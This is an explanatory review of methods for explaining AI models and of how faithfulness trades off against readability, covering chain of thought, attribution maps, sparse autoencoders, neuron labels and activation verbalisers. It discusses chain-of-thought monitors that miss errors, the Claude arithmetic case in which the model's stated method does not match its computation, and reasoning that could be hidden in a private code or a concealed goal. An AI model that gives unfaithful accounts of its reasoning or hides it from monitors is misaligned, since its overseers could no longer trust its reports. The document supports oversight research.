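# Faithfulness and readability across methods for explaining AI models

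## Faithfulness, readability and four ways of explaining a model

An explanation of an AI model is an account, written or drawn for people, of how the model produced an output. People want such accounts because nobody writes the procedure that a trained model follows. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, and training produces the procedure. A large language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation, and it holds the network's internal state at that point. Anyone with the model's files can read every number, but almost none of the numbers means anything to a person.

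Researchers have tried several ways to explain what a model does. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers. A calculation can score how much each word or pixel of the input contributed to the output. A second network can break activations into simpler components, which a language model can then name. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in whole paragraphs. People who oversee AI systems would like to rely on all of these methods, for instance to find out whether a model took a forbidden shortcut. To rely on an explanation, they need to know whether it is true of the model and whether they have understood it.

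### Faithfulness, plausibility, readability, monitorability

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the vocabulary that much later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true. They also name readability, which is how easily and correctly a person can understand what an explanation means. A picture that everyone takes in at a glance but half of them misread is therefore not very readable.

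An explanation can easily have one property without another. A complete printout of a model's weights and activations is perfectly faithful, but no one can read it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a text generator that accompanies a classifier and learns from explanations people wrote. Its output therefore sounds like a person's reasons, but it need not reflect what the classifier computed. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, since an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

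An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose a question-answering system highlights parts of its input as the "reasons" for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will do better with the highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking ones go with the right answers, even though every highlight is random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

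They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it approximates a computation, so a determined critic can always find some input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

We still need to establish what counts as the same computation. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on a few assumptions, which they do not necessarily endorse. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because two people can add by different methods and agree on every sum. A later example depends on this possibility.

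Monitorability, a newer term, means how reliably a given monitor (a person or program that watches for a specified behaviour) can detect that behaviour from what it is allowed to see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that reasoning can be either faithful or monitorable without being both. They had a model analyse computer code for security holes, then gave a jury of three language models the code, the model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. The jury marked each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 test cases, its verdicts matched the human ones 42% of the time, while a jury that always voted "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three reasoning models they tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

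According to one of the analyses the monitor accepted, null characters hidden in a string would make the program reserve too little memory. This is wrong because the functions that measure the string and those that copy it all stop at the same null character. The written analysis may have faithfully recorded the model's own computation, including the mistake. The monitor missed the mistake even though it had all the relevant information.

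Li and colleagues also report the opposite case. They slipped hints from a supposed authority into factual questions, and a monitor correctly separated the cases where the hint had changed the answer from those where it had not. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the effect, so it remains unclear whether the written reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may not have helped much. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. In both tests an observer reads the model's reasoning, then tries either to predict the model's answer to a related question (faithfulness) or to detect an influence that the experimenters planted (monitorability).

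### Chain of thought

A language model produces text one token at a time, adding each new token to the input it uses to compute the next. A chain of thought is the text that the model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives a simple example in which a model is asked how many apples John has left if he starts with 5 and gives 2 to Jane. The model writes that John has 5 apples, that he gives away 2, and that 5 − 2 = 3, before answering 3.

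The written steps can be more than commentary because they come before the answer. By the time the model computes the final "3", the line "5 − 2 = 3" is part of its input, so the model can use it. But the model runs a full pass through its layers for every token, and a single pass is enough to subtract 2 from 5. It could therefore have had the answer before it wrote anything, without needing the steps. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

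Agarwal and colleagues think training pushes models towards plausible explanations. Models learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their replies, and both teach them to produce text that resembles good human reasoning, whether or not the network computes its answers that way.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer is weaker still, since it comes too late to have influenced the answer. People also often don't see the model's original reasoning. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown in a user interface. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need to judge the model's confidence, and it can add coherence that the original lacked.

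Chain of thought costs little to obtain, because the model writes it anyway, and anyone who knows the subject can read it.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores can be displayed as a heat map over the picture.

The simplest version uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for, say, "dog". In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight directly gives its importance. Real networks are far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates them, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map therefore shows the size of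 the derivative at each pixel, using the largest one across the colour channels. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training.

"A small change" is the weak point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

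f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x zero importance, even though the output depends only on x.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the gradient along a whole path instead of at its end. Choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, add up the gradients on the way, and multiply by the distance travelled. For the i-th part of the input:

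IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly the change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

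The scores still depend on the choice of baseline and path, and a heat map shows neither choice. The path matters, for example, when a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and one number rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit for the result to the number that ends at 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost-sharing, averages over the orders in which the inputs could change and splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

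They also require that two networks with the same outputs for every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal computations differ. This is a reasonable condition for assigning credit to inputs, but it means that the map can't show how the network combined them. The map can correctly show which inputs the output depended on, which is only part of the computation under the definition of faithfulness above.

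### Sparse autoencoder features

Explaining how a model produces its output requires looking inside it. Neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, are poor units for this, though they are the obvious ones to examine. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

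Training favours such mixtures, and their toy calculation shows why. Imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron that fires for both is harder to interpret but gives a lower loss. Networks also seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an idea called superposition.

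A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those combinations. It is a separate, small network that rebuilds activations from a few active components drawn from a large learned dictionary. The components are its features, and each is a direction in the space of activations. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder takes an activation x and computes how strongly each feature is present:

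fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. A decoder then adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts everything so as to make two terms small together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ, and pushes most features to exactly zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Current dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with under 1% active at a time, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

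Neither term in the loss measures meaning. Researchers hope that a network forced to describe each activation with a handful of components will learn components that match concepts, and often it does. But it can fail in known ways. A feature can appear to track a concept while another feature covers an arbitrary set of exceptions. Two features can also split the vocabulary of mathematics in a way that no person could describe. Each half looks clean when an analyst inspects it alone, as Kim and colleagues point out, so checking one feature at a time will miss the fault. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

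What comes out of an SAE is a list of feature numbers and strengths. A feature has no name.

### Neuron labels

A neuron label is a short phrase, usually written by a language model, for what a neuron or feature responds to. The method has changed little since 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied it to neurons. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the neuron or feature is active, and collect the passages where it fires most strongly. They then show those passages to a language model and ask what they have in common. If the strongest passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label will be something like "mathematical terms". If they contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve", it will be "misspellings".

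*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives typical settings: passages of 32 tokens centred on the point of strongest activation, activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a request for one concise description. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses a prompt that describes each neuron to the labelling model as looking for some particular thing in a short document, then has the model grade how well the examples fit its own answer.

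Automation made labels cheap, but many are still poor. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model and scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. Just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or better. SAE features do much better than neurons on the measures in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

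A label leaves out several things about its feature. It is based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, but a feature that is specific when it fires strongly may fire weakly on all sorts of text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one remedy, which sorts the strongest 1% of activations into five clusters and writes a description for each, though this makes the label longer. Labels of this kind also cover only what activates a feature, not how it affects the output, and two features with the same trigger can have different effects.

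Kim and colleagues worry that language models both write and grade the labels, with no correct answer to check them against. A low grade also doesn't show whether the SAE produced a feature with no coherent pattern or the labelling model missed a pattern that was there, such as a shared word ending or topic.

### Activation verbalisers

Describing a feature with a phrase, or an activation with a list of phrases, leaves out a lot of detail. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in prose, or to answer questions about them, without using a dictionary of features. There are two main designs.

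Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built the question-answering kind. They run the target model on some text and save activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle, itself a copy of the target with further training, which contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation and an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. As the oracle processes the prompt, the researchers add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

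h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers as a language model would answer any question. It learns from about a million examples with known answers: questions about hidden instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to supply the words just before or after the activations. In one demonstration, the target had learned to hint at the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle named the word from the activations.

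An oracle answers the questions people ask. But researchers train it only on cases where they already know the answer, so they have to trust it to generalise to other cases.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and must produce the activation again. The design resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of English where the SAE has its sparse list of features, and the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

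L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor came closest to that activation.

The usual report of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

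Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate score 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any sense a person would recognise. A private code would work as well if both networks learned it. Two precautions keep the text in English. Before the main training, both networks are trained on summaries of the source text written by another Claude model, which alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier style. So an NLA's descriptions are readable because of the summaries and the penalty, and whatever faithfulness they have comes from the reconstruction loss. A good reconstruction does not guarantee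 that every sentence is true, and the descriptions contain confabulations, which are fluent claims that are false or have no basis in the activation. Some confabulations get the theme right but invent a detail. For example, when a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text.

### One sum, two accounts

A case small enough to check by hand shows most clearly how far two explanations of one output can diverge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59.

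When told to answer in one word, Claude gave 95. The researchers then asked how it had got that answer, and it described the method children learn at school: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens".

Their second account was an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature drives another. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, a cross-layer transcoder takes the network's state as it enters a layer and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will add to it, so its features stand in for steps of computation. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

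In the graph, the model computes the sum along parallel paths. One path estimates its rough size. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit exactly. A feature for a second number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for a sum ending in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model reaches the answer without carrying a digit.

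Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the graph in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, by suppressing features in Claude. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. That result alone does not favour the graph over the school method, which also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The better evidence is that suppressing the last digits left the rough-size path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough sizes left the last-digit path intact, whereas in the school method the tens depend on the carry from the ones. The match was not perfect, since suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic.

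According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training rewarded right answers, whatever method the network used. Neither process made its explanations match its method.

This example is limited evidence about chains of thought. Claude gave its account after the answer, so the account could not have affected the 95. If Claude had written out the carrying first, those digits would have been part of its input, and it might well have used them.

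Claude's written account takes a few seconds to read. The reader learns a correct way to add and that Claude can describe it, but comes away with a false belief about how Claude itself added. The reader gets no hint that this belief is false, because the arithmetic is right and the method is familiar.

The graph takes much more work to produce. The transcoder has to be trained first. Even after automatic pruning, a typical graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people then have to label the features and group them by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this work takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published diagrams simplify the pruned graphs further. The graph also describes a stand-in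 for Claude built with the transcoder, so only experiments on Claude can show how far the graph is true of it.

Labels were part of the difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. For the addition features, they plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which showed the patterns much more clearly than ordinary text would have. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 also fires in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where it is doing the same sum. The year before *Polymer*'s first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. A labelling model that saw only the tables and citations would have struggled to arrive at "6 + 9".

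An attribution map of the same sum would presumably give high scores to 36 and 59. The map would be faithful about which inputs mattered, but it could not show whether the model used carrying or the parallel paths, because both use the same inputs and give 95.

### The usual placement, as a hypothesis

The addition case fits a common way of sorting the methods, in which readability and faithfulness trade off against each other.

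| Method | Readability | Faithfulness | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | High | Low or uncertain | Ordinary prose, from a model whose training favours convincing text |
| Attribution map | High at a glance | Partial | Calculated from the model itself, but limited to which inputs mattered |
| SAE features | Low | High | Built from the model's activations, in thousands of unnamed directions |
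| Neuron labels | High | No better than the feature underneath | A short phrase that rests on a sample of strong activations |

It is unclear where activation verbalisers fit in this comparison. They produce prose, like a chain of thought, and work from activations, like an SAE, so they might combine the strengths of both methods or the weaknesses of both.

This sorting is a hypothesis, and one arithmetic example is thin support for it. It assumes that SAE features are faithful to the computation because they are built from activations, but a dictionary that splits concepts arbitrarily could be both hard to read and misleading. Labels already seem less faithful than their row suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's labels and found them far from faithful, even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. If the sorting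 is right, features should be more faithful than written reasoning but less readable when both are tested in the same way. A method that did well on both properties, or badly on both, would count against it.

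## What theory says about the trade-off

Several people have tried to settle mathematically whether readability and faithfulness have to conflict. Their answers depend heavily on how they define a simple explanation and a match with the model.

### Mismatch plus complexity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put both properties into one formula. Their method, LIME, explains a single prediction of a model f by fitting a simpler model g to it. It makes many altered copies of the input x, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs f on each copy. It then looks for the g that makes this sum smallest:

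L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how far g's outputs are from f's on the altered copies, and πₓ gives more weight to copies close to x. Ω measures how complex g is. If g is a weighted sum of words, for example, Ω can count the words it uses. The first term penalises unfaithfulness near x, and the second penalises length, which stands in for poor readability.

A small example shows how the two terms pull against each other. Suppose the model is

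f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

and the five inputs vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared weights, 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 16. An explanation that names only x₁ accounts for 9/16 of it. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 0.1 for each input named.

| Inputs named | Variance explained | Mismatch | Mismatch plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
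| 1 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

With this penalty, the best explanation includes two inputs. With a penalty below 0.0625 per input, it would include all five. The formula doesn't determine the right penalty, so a person has to decide how much mismatch to accept for a shorter explanation.

Even the better natural language autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variance. In this example, an explanation with that score leaves out three of the five inputs. The missing information can matter a great deal. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. This linear copy captured 92% of the variance in the network's output, but the missing 8% included whatever made the network better than a linear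 model. The copy explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained on the costs directly.

A single term can explain all of f. If we define z as 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, the explanation becomes "the output is z". This is perfectly faithful and as short as possible, but it helps only readers who already know z as a concept, because explaining z by listing its weights would bring back all five terms. For instance, a consumer price index is a weighted sum of a very large number of prices, but newspapers can report it as one number because readers have learned roughly what it means.

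The trade-off therefore depends on the vocabulary of the explanation. A richer vocabulary makes explanations shorter, but readers need some of the effort this saves to understand the terms. SAE features are directions like z. A few dozen of them can describe an activation that would otherwise take thousands of numbers, but each feature needs a label, and the label can be wrong.

### Short programs and short proofs

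Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a general argument that simpler explanations must be less accurate. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a function's outputs. Suppose the shortest program for an explanation g is shorter than the shortest program for the model f by more than a small constant. If g matched f on every input, g's program would also compute f, so f's shortest program could be no longer than g's. This contradicts the assumption, so g must differ from f on at least one input.

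The proof works, but its conclusion is weak because the one input could be gibberish that nobody would type. Rao also says the error must be at least as large as the smallest possible change in the model's output. When outputs vary continuously, as probabilities do, there is no smallest change above zero, so this minimum guarantees nothing about the error's size.

Rao's explanations also need to match only the model's outputs, so the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 would count as a perfect explanation of every sum Claude gets right, even though Claude doesn't add that way.

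Program length is also a poor measure of readability, since a very short program can be impossible for a person to follow. Rao points out that switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed constant, which becomes negligible for complex functions. For a human reader, though, that constant includes the vocabulary they have to learn, such as the meaning of z or of a whole dictionary of SAE features, and it could easily be larger than the explanation itself.

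An explanation that allows some error can approximate a smooth function by cutting the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output for each. With ten divisions per input, this takes 100 cubes for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Rao argues that such exponential growth is intrinsic to explaining smooth functions. That can't be true of all of them, because a weighted sum of ten inputs is smooth and needs only ten weights. How long an explanation must be depends on how much structure the model has and whether anyone has found it.

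Explanations that cover only a small region can be much simpler, which is the reasoning behind LIME. A smooth model's output is almost constant close enough to any input, so a single number can match it there within any tolerance. But that number doesn't show which inputs mattered. A simple explanation can also fit one region and fail in the next. Eshbaugh fitted a linear model to mimic a network that predicted California house prices. The linear model captured about 65% of the variance in the middle of the income range, but only 29% in the lowest tenth.

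Rao uses these results to derive a trilemma in which regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand and negligible error all at once. This is plausible if an explanation has to reproduce the whole model, but few overseers need that much. For example, someone checking whether a model used a leaked answer doesn't need to know how it translates Finnish. Rao's own proposals include requirements tied to a purpose, which specify the relevant inputs and how much error is tolerable for them.

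Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a trade-off between length and accuracy in real but tiny networks. They trained 151 networks, built like language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single attention layer, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. They worked out from the weights that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copy the number that gets the most.

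They used this interpretation to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on a network's weights with an argument that the calculation cannot overstate the accuracy. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, gives the exact accuracy (99.92% on average) and requires no understanding of how the network works. A proof that handles the main paths through the network separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. One that uses the whole interpretation takes about 2 million and guarantees 70.2%.

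The networks were equally accurate throughout, and only the accuracy that could be proved fell. A short proof must use the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves out. Small errors in different parts of the network might cancel in practice, but unless someone can explain why, the proof must allow for them adding up. When Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices with simple approximations at once, the worst case became so bad that the guarantee was useless.

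More accurate explanations gave better guarantees for the same proof length. Some of the short proofs treat the attention calculation as though a single pattern, more attention to larger numbers, accounted for all of it. This was closer to the truth for some networks than for others, and those networks got better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the number of arithmetic operations doesn't measure reading effort. A person can understand "attend to the largest number and copy it" in seconds but couldn't read through 2 million operations.

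### What a score for each input can settle

The inputs in the five-weight example were independent. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. Then a model with weights of 2 and 3 on them gives the same outputs as one with weights of 3 and 2. Training could produce either model, but their weights rank x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly related in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair of inputs) at the same time. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging the scores over many retrained models restores stability, but it means reporting some inputs as tied. The result is less of a problem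 for an overseer with one deployed model than for a scientist, because the ranking may be right about that model, even though the next version could reverse it.

Even for a single trained model, a score can be misleading. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. The method must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

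With only one input feature, the score must equal f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x, whatever the function does in between. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises steadily over this range. The second model's output rises to 2 at the halfway point, then falls, and is still falling at the input. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but a slightly larger input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

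Bilodeau and colleagues prove the same for models with many inputs. Suppose a loan applicant uses the scores to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Whatever rule the applicant applies to the scores, its worst-case error rates are no better than those of random guessing. The theorem assumes a baseline outside the region of interest and a class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, whose outputs can curve between that region and the baseline. The scores work for linear models, and plain gradients work for sufficiently small changes to the input of any model that has a gradient there.

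Whether a score is faithful depends on the question it is meant to answer. Sundararajan and colleagues counted the zero gradient at x = 2 in the one-input ReLU example as a failure. But if the question is whether a small change to x would change the output, zero is correct and the 1 from integrated gradients is misleading.

Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

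A faithful answer can still be easy to read. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The result is a plain yes or no, which is easy to read but takes more computation and answers only that one question.

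People often try to make attribution maps for images more readable by making them less grainy. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The smoother map is easier to look at, but it describes a smoothed version of the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed networks the explanation gap. They measure a map's complexity by its average spatial frequency, which is high for fine speckle, and estimate the gap by how much a method changes that frequency.

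For one image classifier, the raw gradient map had a complexity of 0.390 and a gap of zero, while SmoothGrad had a complexity of 0.286 and a gap of 0.104. The two SmoothGrad figures must add up to 0.390 because the gap is estimated as the drop in frequency from the raw gradient map. This measure therefore makes a trade-off inevitable for a fixed network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also replaced the network's ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve and retrained the classifier. The new classifier's raw gradient map had a complexity of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad had achieved on the original, and the gap was still zero. So a trade-off that seems fixed for one model may be milder for another. But they measured the gap against the raw gradient, so the raw gradient always scores zero, whatever its faults. The researchers didn't test whether people understand the smoother maps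 any better.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A chain of thought may avoid the trade-off because it can be part of the computation it explains, whereas an attribution map or a simplified copy of the model is separate from that computation. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back on later passes.

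*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who use this to distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from rationalisation. On an easy task, such as the sum about John's apples, the text may only justify an answer the model already has. Emmons and colleagues argue that earlier demonstrations of unfaithful reasoning came from tasks of this sort. On a task the model can't do without writing, it has to do the computation in the text, so a monitor should be able to read it there. In experiments that clearly met this condition, monitorability had been perfect or nearly perfect.

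If the argument is right, written reasoning is most trustworthy on the hardest tasks, which would presumably include any elaborate plan to deceive an overseer. Readers also have little new vocabulary to learn. But limited depth only forces the model to store its intermediate results in the text, and abbreviations or a private code could serve just as well as plain English. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Bürger and colleagues object more directly that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

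### Identifying an activation and explaining it

The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder also writes in ordinary English, but the reconstructor only has to recover the activation from those words. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can make this possible without being true. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, just as a witness's description can pick a suspect out of a police line-up without reliably establishing what the suspect did.

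Their main example is a description in two parts. The first part says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. In that case, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, which might be very little.

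Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, can reply that the score favours true statements to some extent. They removed individual claims about the source text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims.

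Šekrst and Geld answer that this would be expected if the score rewarded closeness to the activation, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. They add that the trends were noisy and that the rate of confabulation stayed flat during training, whereas an objective that penalized falsehoods should have reduced it. Still, if true claims are usually the closest, a high score is some evidence that a description is true, at least in its broad content. The experiment gives no such evidence for claims about what the model is doing with that content, because it tested only claims about the text.

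The developers can also point out that editing a description sometimes changes the model's behaviour as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the behaviour. But the evidence comes from observing the model after the edit, not from the reconstruction score, which would be just as high for a wrong description that led to the same activation.

The most persuasive reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated reconstruction as proof. They supported each case study with another method, and they advise people to read descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, but they worry that independent checks are missing where overseers most need them, such as when a model may be hiding a goal or may believe it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test the second case by making prompts more realistic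 and steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. But an activation that only encoded whether prompts looked artificial could have changed in the same way.

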